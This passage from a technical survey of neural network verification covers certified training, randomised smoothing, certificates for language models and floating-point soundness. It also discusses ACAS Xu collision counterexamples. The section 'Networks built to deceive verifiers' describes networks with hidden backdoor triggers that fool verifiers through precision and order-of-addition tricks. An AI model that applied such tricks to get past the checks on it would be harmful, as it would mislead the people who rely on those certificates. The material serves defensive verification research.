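Another difficulty is softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. The weights are positive and always add up to 1, but separate ranges for each weight lose this fact. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights:

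- the first lies between 0.5 and 0.7
- the second lies between 0.3 and 0.5
- the third lies between 0.2 and 0.4

The weights sum to 1. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3, so the first is always larger than the second by at least 0.2. A verifier can prove this if it tracks the sum, but not from these ranges alone, which allow the first two weights both to be 0.5.

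The competition's transformers are also much simpler than those in normal use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism). The benchmark's designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Training networks for certification

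Developers can use certified training, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Interval bounds have been part of certified training since Gowal and colleagues used them in 2018. A recent method, MTL-IBP, trains the network to reduce a mixture of its error on adversarial examples and a worst-case error from interval bounds.

The competition includes six networks trained in this way. Their developers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more units in each layer:

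| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

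Certification at these radii requires giving up a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Bastani and colleagues studied in 2016 classified 91.31% of test images correctly, without any certificate. The best network here for radius 8/255 classifies 57.74% correctly, and only about a third of its test images have a certificate. For most products, an error rate above 40% on unaltered images would be a much bigger problem than adversarial examples.

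Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Those failed attempts alone took almost 35 days of computing. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for this line of research, because better training is of limited use if the guarantees take too much computing to establish.

The unsolved queries leave it unclear which network is more robust. At radius 2/255, the smaller CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, compared with 60.28% for the wide network. But if both networks turned out to be robust on every unsolved query, the smaller one would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. A faster verifier could therefore reverse the ranking.

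The table also has fewer unsolved queries at radius 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger radius makes a given network harder to verify. The networks at the two radii are different, and a plausible explanation is that training for the larger radius pushes a network harder towards functions for which simple bounds are tight and reduces its accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Another way to deal with large networks is to ignore what happens inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, by voting. They add random noise to a picture many times, run f on every noisy copy, and let g answer with the most frequent label. The noise in each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

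g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Suppose f gives the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same label everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 in 99% of cases.

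Like the certificates for shifted distributions, the formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. If an attacker moves a picture by a distance r, the winning label's probability falls at worst from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This lower bound reaches one half when r equals R, so no other label can win at a smaller distance. The argument holds for any f, whatever the network's size or design.

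If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, the winning label still gets at least about 91% of the votes.

Whether a radius of 1.16 is large depends on the kind of change. It covers turning one input value from black to white, a distance of 1. But a typical picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 input values after resizing. Changing all of them by the same amount t gives a Euclidean distance of √150,528 × t, or about 388t. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers such a change only up to 0.003 per value, or 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness step. Covering a full step would take a radius of about 1.52.

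Randomized smoothing brought certificates to ImageNet. Cohen et al. reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying the image. No exact verifier comes close to this on ImageNet-sized images. But if every pixel value changes equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

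A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the added noise also hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.5, the noise is typically about half the range from black to white. An ordinary network does badly on such pictures, so p falls and the radius shrinks. Developers therefore train the network on noisy pictures or remove the noise before classifying them.

Sampling takes most of the computation. Because p is not known exactly, the certifier has to estimate it from a limited number of runs and use a value that is very likely too low. Suppose f gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.91, an increase of about 55% for a hundred times as many runs. An ordinary classification needs only one run.

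A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten out of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

The certificate covers the voting classifier g, not the original network f. If a company certifies g but runs f once per picture to save time, the product it sells has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the company has to use g in operation too, which requires more runs of f per picture.

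### Proofs about language models

The first proofs about the overall performance of transformers, the type of neural network used for language models, covered only very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

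One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every list. This is manageable for lists of four numbers that can each take 64 values, since there are about 16.8 million of them, but it soon becomes impossible for longer lists. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by using mechanistic interpretability to work out how the weights do the task, then turning the explanation into a proof. Better explanations gave better bounds, but every part of the model the researchers couldn't explain added some error to the bound, and these errors compounded.

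Their proofs covered every possible input, which no pointwise certificate does. But the researchers had to understand the model first, and its task of picking the largest number is far simpler than writing text.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied a pointwise property of a real language model, the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They asked whether its most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that this token stays ahead of the next 19 most likely tokens. When they included all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, they could certify only 20 of the 50 prompts.

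These certificates are weaker than they sound, partly because they cover such small neighbourhoods. The researchers estimate that the allowed changes are only 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another. Each neighbourhood therefore contains no other sentence, and a user who can only type text can't produce any of the altered inputs.

The other reason is that part of the calculation relies on sampling. The method approximates the model near the prompt with a simpler function, estimates the approximation error from samples, and doubles the estimate to be safe. In 450 attempts across GPT-2 and a smaller model, attacks found no false certificate. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the doubled estimate is always large enough. A strict formula for the error exists but gives weaker bounds.

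Verification time also rose steeply with model size. The method took about 22 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small to certify which token an attention head in the second layer attends to most. The same kind of query took about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters, even at half the perturbation radius. On the medium model, the method certified only 41% of cases, while attacks had failed to break 91%.

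Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, and verify one layer at a time instead. To learn what a layer represents, researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate it, then interpret that network. Ladner and Althoff computed a guaranteed limit on how far the imitation can deviate from the original when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms.

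The guaranteed limit on error was fairly loose for GPT-2, and looser in later layers. Attacks found large errors there too, so the verifier wasn't the only cause of the loose limit. Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features in a sentence were guaranteed to stay among the top 20.

The layer proofs also don't combine into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff run the altered sentences through the model and build each layer's neighbourhood from the numbers that reach that layer. A full proof would have to carry the original sentence's neighbourhood through every layer, and the neighbourhood would grow looser along the way.

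One of their results suggests that faster verifiers would not be enough. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. In those cases, the strict property that the prediction stays the same is false, so no verifier could prove it. It's also debatable whether the changes are errors, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation.

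Verification can handle much larger models if the proof concerns a single prompt and allows no changes to it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It computes a range that is certain to contain the probability that a model's response passes a chosen check, such as a program that looks for insecure code.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses:

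1. It starts with an empty response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token.
2. It picks the most probable unfinished response and runs the model again to get the probabilities of the next token.
3. If the most probable response in the tree is complete, it runs the check on it and records a pass or a failure.
4. It repeats this until time runs out or the range is narrow enough.

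Suppose the completed responses that pass have a total probability of 55%, those that fail have 25%, and the remaining 20% is unresolved. The probability of passing must then lie between 55% and 75%. If the developer requires at least 90%, the prompt fails no matter how the remaining 20% is resolved.

The obstacle is the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The range narrows quickly if a few responses hold most of the probability, but it stays wide if the probability is spread over a very large number of slightly different texts. To prove that a prompt passes with a probability of at least 99%, BEAVER would have to find and check responses that together hold at least 99% of the probability.

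Wadhwa and colleagues proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky with their tool as with a sampling method that also gives sound bounds. They then drew prompts at random from a collection in which hostile instructions surround a request. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that collection were risky for every model and every task. Like certified accuracy on a test set, this rate applies to one collection, and all of these results depend on how well the chosen check captures real harm.

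BEAVER needs only the model's output probabilities, so it avoids the bounds on attention that make other proofs require so much computation. Other methods for large models also avoid analysing the network itself. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists several, including certificates for a filter placed around the model, statistical guarantees for a distribution of prompts, and monitors that check a system's actions while it runs. It notes that none of these methods gives a worst-case bound on what the transformer itself computes.

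A more theoretical approach replaces the model with something easier to reason about. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to weighted automata, which are simple machines that step through a text and assign it a number. Mathematicians already have methods for analyzing these machines. The paper also gives a statistical test of whether two weighted automata produce the same distribution of texts, up to a chosen tolerance. The test could eventually help compare two versions of a model, but the paper's abstract describes the amount of computation required as an open challenge.

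## The verified network and the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as a mathematical function in which every addition and multiplication is exact. The deployed program rounds after almost every operation, and it may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A certificate that is correct for the function can therefore be false for the program.

The verified network and the deployed network can differ even before any rounding happens. Engineers usually build a network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to an exchange format such as ONNX, and give the exported file to the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. One export method records the operations of a single sample run, so it can miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs. And if the exported file pads the edges of an image differently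 from the deployed network, the verifier may issue a valid certificate for a network other than the deployed one.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 binary digits and double precision (float64) keeps 53. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so the computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1. If it always rounds towards minus infinity, the result of a sum depends on the order:

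- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ before it subtracts.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel first.

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times.

A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides the sum among many small processors. The order in which it combines their results depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. Engineers can force every run to use the same order, but this reduces performance and takes engineering effort, according to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network outputs up to a tolerance.

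### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce, given its precision, rounding and possible orders of addition. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this makes them only theoretically sound. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't make it practically sound either, because its bounds would still describe the exact network.

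In floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ can depend on the order of addition. In double precision, rounding to the nearest number with ties to even turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then 2⁵³ + 2, then 2. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 before subtracting 2⁵³ loses both 1s to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the bounds.

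Szász and his co-authors proved that this is a general problem for interval arithmetic. If the program always adds in one known order, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, the bounds contain the program's output. If the program may add in any order, there are always inputs for which some order of addition in the verifier gives bounds that miss a possible output. Line-substitution methods such as CROWN have the same weakness, because on simple sums they reduce to interval arithmetic. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

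### Networks built to deceive verifiers

To test this on real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid sums like these in an MNIST network. Each sum detects a particular precision or order of addition. When it does, the network switches to wrong answers, and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of the resulting networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten.

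The experiment tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would certify none of them, because for each image the network can give a wrong answer in some environment.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Set-ups misled |
|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
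| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The harder version misled MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN. The other four set-ups caught it, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since their proofs show that detection isn't guaranteed. The hardest version's score makes it look more alarming than it is, because none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered its wrong answers.

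These networks were built to deceive verifiers, and ordinary training is very unlikely to put 2⁵³ and 1 in the same sum. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often a certificate for an ordinary network is false. It matters more to a company that gets its network from a supplier it doesn't trust, because a verifier could pass a network with a backdoor that activates only on certain hardware.

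### False certificates for ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested normally trained networks using certificates from the verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes in exact fractions and requires an input's margin to exceed L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz bound and ε is the radius. Since L is usually larger than necessary, the slack might absorb any rounding in the network.

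It doesn't always. For three image networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that lie within the certified radius of each other but get different answers from the running network. The radii depend on the precision:

| Precision | Euclidean radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A single brightness step in one pixel value is a distance of about 0.004. The float32 counterexamples are at least about two thousand times smaller, too small to show up in an ordinary image file. Murray also searched at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificate for any test image in float32. The search could have missed some, but it is good evidence that rounding seldom matters for normally trained float32 networks at useful radii.

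The certifier never checks that the rounding errors are small, though, and someone who controls the weights can make them large. Murray added one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so the addition introduces rounding errors that the subtraction doesn't remove. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 for CIFAR-10.

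Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin. The new check subtracts L × ε from the margin the running network reports, then subtracts a limit on the rounding error at the original input and another limit that holds everywhere in the neighbourhood. If the result is positive, the answer can't change. The proof has several conditions:

- The network consists of ordinary fully connected layers, and its activation function adds no rounding of its own. ReLU qualifies, but sigmoid doesn't.
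- The computer follows the standard rules for rounding to the nearest number.
- No calculation overflows for any input in the neighbourhood.
- L is a valid limit throughout the neighbourhood.

The limit on rounding error holds for any order of addition, so the certificate remains valid if the order varies. Murray leaves merged operations and special low-precision hardware to future work.

The cost in certified accuracy varies widely. The last column below uses an extra float64 run of the network to measure some of the rounding error, which gives tighter limits:

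| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32 rounding included | With the float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same design, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Murray traces it to the CIFAR-10 inputs, which are much larger relative to the certified radius and so allow more rounding error. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies nothing at float16, although rounding errors are largest there.

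### Directed rounding and fixed-point arithmetic

With directed rounding, a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding in its own calculation can't push the true value outside the bounds. This makes the bounds a little wider. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, claim floating-point soundness for their tool on ordinary processors. Directed rounding gives practical soundness only if the verifier also matches the program's order of addition or allows for every order, as Murray does.

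Including the network's rounding in the bounds can reduce certified accuracy much more. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for the network's rounding and handles networks of this size. Accounting for float32 rounding cut ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had configured it to count less rounding than it should. Szász and colleagues had also used their hidden detectors to mislead methods from ERAN.

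Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by storing each number as a whole multiple of a small unit. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order doesn't matter, and only multiplications need rounding. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible way to make verification sound in practice but didn't test it. Engineers would have to verify the network after converting it to fixed-point, because a certificate for the original wouldn't apply to the converted network.

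Another option is to translate the network into C code and give it to a general-purpose program verifier, which analyzes the actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 912 problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. Most attempts were inconclusive, and 3% of the verdicts were wrong. The most successful tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. According to Murray, the largest network in this collection has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest one he certified.

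### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted the "incorrect results (or missing CE)" in the regular track of the 2026 competition, where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
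| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools gave no incorrect answers. Agate, which gave 84% of the incorrect answers, was an early prototype, and its developer attributes the errors to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. All 254 of its correct answers were proofs, which is consistent with this explanation. The count of incorrect answers doesn't separate spoiled counterexamples from false proofs, which are far more dangerous.

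A count of zero detected errors doesn't prove that a tool is correct either. For most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false "holds" is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One solution is to test tools on problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the 2025 SoundnessBench problems had a counterexample, often one that was hard for attacks to find, so a tool that answered "holds" probably had a bug.

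Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, test verifiers on networks that are certain to be robust. For example, if an input x can vary only between 0.4 and 0.6, then ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6) is always zero. If the first layer passes on only such constant values, the network's output can't change, however complicated the later layers are. The tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in popular verifiers.

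Tolerances also affected how the competition judged counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small amount, so the judges could in principle accept both a proof that a property holds and a counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rule, the input must meet its condition exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against a tool that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because their reference run also uses floating point and its rounding could decide a very close case.

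### Checkable proofs and verified certifiers

Users normally have to trust a verifier when it reports that a property holds. Proving the verifier's code correct would solve this, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls that close to infeasible for a mature tool.

Some verifiers therefore write down their proof so that a separate program, a proof checker, can confirm it. For the two-ReLU network at radius 0.7, the proof would consist of the split on h₂ and the inequality that settles each half. The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the square and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't need the code that chose the split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that only the checker then has to be proved correct. The verifier Marabou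 has a checker of this kind, but it is written in C++ and uses floating point, so it could also have rounding errors.

Few verifiers can produce such proofs. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker for them, and it works only for small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. The proofs can also be very long. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened them by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Elboher, Isac and colleagues are working on two-part proofs in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). One part shows that the property holds for a simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, though Ladner and colleagues name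 this as a long-term goal.

Tobler and colleagues showed that the code of a simple enough certifier can be proved correct. Theirs uses exact fractions, so computing the limits for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray does this in about 20 seconds by using float64 and tracking the rounding error. With the help of AI tools, he proved the underlying mathematics in Rocq, a program that checks proofs, and wrote the 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates. Rocq would reject an invalid step in the proofs, but the Python has not been proved correct and depends on testing and human review.

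George and colleagues try to close more of the gap with a system, built in the proof assistant Lean, that uses one definition of the network for training, running and verification. The system can also check certificates from other verifiers against that definition, using either exact or float32 arithmetic. The proofs do not cover the system's fast GPU routines, so a user who runs the network on a GPU still has to trust that code.

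## Robustness of a system that contains a neural network

A certificate applies to only one run of the network, from one input to one output, even if the deployed program computes exactly the function in the proof. A car or an aircraft runs its network many times, and each output affects what the sensors pick up next.

System-level robustness concerns the requirements of the whole system. A collision avoidance system, for example, might have to keep an aircraft at least 500 feet from any other despite gusts of wind, noisy sensors and a pilot who reacts late. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the requirements for autonomous vehicles also have to be valid.

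An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network. Pointwise robustness is an example, and so is the rule that the network must output a turn command whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A closed-loop property concerns a network that acts repeatedly on an environment whose next state depends on the network's outputs. One example is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. Proving this also requires a model of the environment, which describes how fast the controlled aircraft turns and what the other aircraft may do.

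### How errors build up

Suppose a network steers a car along a lane, and a verifier has proved that the network never adds more than 1 centimetre of error per step. Let d(t) be the car's distance from the centre of the lane after t steps, in metres, with d(0) = 0. In the worst case:

d(t + 1) = a × d(t) + 0.01

The number a is the factor by which the rest of the loop multiplies an existing error at each step. The error shrinks by a tenth per step if a is 0.9 and grows by a tenth if a is 1.1, much as a balanced broom falls faster the further it tips.

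| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m |
| 25 | 0.09 m | 0.25 m | 0.98 m |
| 50 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 11.6 m |

The verifier proved the same bound on the network's error in all three columns. With a = 0.9, the car's error always stays just below 10 centimetres, but with a = 1.1 it grows until the car leaves the road. Showing that the car is safe therefore requires knowing a, which depends on the car, as well as a bound on the network's error.

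For a = 0.9, a short proof covers any number of steps. If d is at most 0.1, the next d is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1, so a car inside the 10-centimetre strip can't leave it. Engineers call such a set of states forward invariant.

The verifier will have proved the 1-centimetre bound only for some range of positions, say within half a metre of the centre, because the camera's images are different further out. When a = 1.1, the car can cross that limit at step 19, and from then on the bound itself is unproven.

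A loop can also correct a network's mistakes, so a system can be robust even though its network sometimes gives a wrong answer. If one wrong answer pushes the car a metre to the side and the network then makes no more errors, the offset shrinks to about half a centimetre within 50 steps when a = 0.9.

### The ACAS Xu prototype

ACAS Xu is the best-known test of the difference, and its networks have been a standard subject for open-loop proofs since 2017. The system tells an unmanned aircraft, called the ownship, how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* reports that the table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for older aircraft computers according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks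 that need about 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

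The open-loop proofs didn't show that the system prevents collisions. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* pointed out that nobody had yet proved that it does so for all initial positions of the aircraft.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to supply that proof. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. Their environment model is very favourable to the system:

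- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship keeps a constant speed and follows all advice immediately and exactly.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The system gives advice once a second, and the analysis checks the distance only at those moments.

Bak and Tran admit that many of these assumptions are strong, but argue that the system should at least be safe under them. A collision under these ideal conditions is therefore strong evidence against the system, while a proof of safety under them is weaker evidence for it.

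One method rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network runs. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of computing bounds for its ReLUs. This works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few input variables.

To avoid trying every possible flight, the program starts at the collision. Bak and Tran divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small sets and searched backwards from each:

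1. Take a set of unsafe states and one possible last piece of advice.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the advice stays the same.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard the states in which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat the process from the states that remain.

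If no states remain, the system can't reach that collision. If the search gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles, the limit of the system's range), it has found a path from a safe start to a collision.

That path comes from the system with rounding, so the program reruns the simulation from the same starting position with the original networks. If the aircraft also come too close in this run, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process always ends, either with a proof for the rounded system or with a counterexample in the original one.

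### Collisions under ideal conditions

The search usually found a counterexample in the original system within a minute. In one case, the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow ownship couldn't get away in time, and the aircraft passed within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

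In another, more worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, had already cleared the intruder's path. The published starting positions imply that the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But the system ordered a right turn after seven seconds and kept the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds. By then the ownship had turned almost 90 degrees and was 254 feet from the intruder. No single order caused this, so checking orders one at a time could easily miss it.

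The intruders in these two cases fly at about the speed of sound, which few aircraft do. A third case is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because the intruder flies at 390 feet per second (about 430 kilometres an hour) and the ownship at 111. After more than two minutes, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the aircraft come too close shortly afterwards.

Bak and Tran think the likely cause is how the system measures direction. An intruder directly behind the ownship is at both 180 and −180 degrees, so when the intruder crosses from one side to the other, the network's input jumps by 360 degrees even though the aircraft have hardly moved. A pointwise certificate wouldn't reveal this, because a small neighbourhood around 180 contains no inputs near −180.

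### The proof for fast aircraft

Many of the counterexamples had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with ownship speeds limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The search found no path to a collision. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

The proof covers the system with rounding, not the original networks. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to its product by building the rounding in, and Bak and Tran suggest that this design could be attractive for certification.

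The range of speeds is a bigger limitation. At 1,000 feet per second, or about 1,100 kilometres an hour, the ownship would be flying faster than an airliner. When Bak and Tran tried speeds between 950 and 1,000, they again found a collision in the original system, with the ownship at 964 feet per second.

The once-a-second check could miss moments when the aircraft are too close. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. According to Bak and Tran, known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

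### Comparison with 1.5 million simulations

Earlier researchers had tested the prototype in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and manoeuvres drawn from real flights. They estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they couldn't tell from these simulations whether the noise or the system itself was the cause.

Bak and Tran ran simulations under their own ideal assumptions, choosing speeds and directions at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with their vertical separation shrinking. At the same altitude, batches averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. In those collisions, the ownship's speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the slow and fast aircraft.) With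 shrinking vertical separation, batches averaged only 0.07 collisions, so a single batch would probably have contained none.

Random simulation also missed the more extreme speeds at which the system fails:

| Speed in a collision, in feet per second | Found in 150 million simulations | Found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |
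| Fastest ownship, shrinking vertical separation | 343 | 964 |

Simulation is still useful for estimating how often collisions occur, which the backward search can't. Evaluators of such systems usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the approach from behind.

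### Whether pointwise robustness supports a safety claim

Two years earlier, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan had criticised pointwise robustness in the verification chapter of TIGARS, the report on autonomous road vehicles by Bloomfield and colleagues. They found no safety claim about an autonomous vehicle that a pointwise certificate could support. They argue, among other things, that pixel distance is a poor match for human vision and that it is impossible to predict all future inputs. They also list seven attributes that matter for safety, including reliability, availability and security, and note that research on formal specifications has dealt almost entirely with robustness. They conclude that pointwise robustness isn't a research priority for real-time safety-critical systems.

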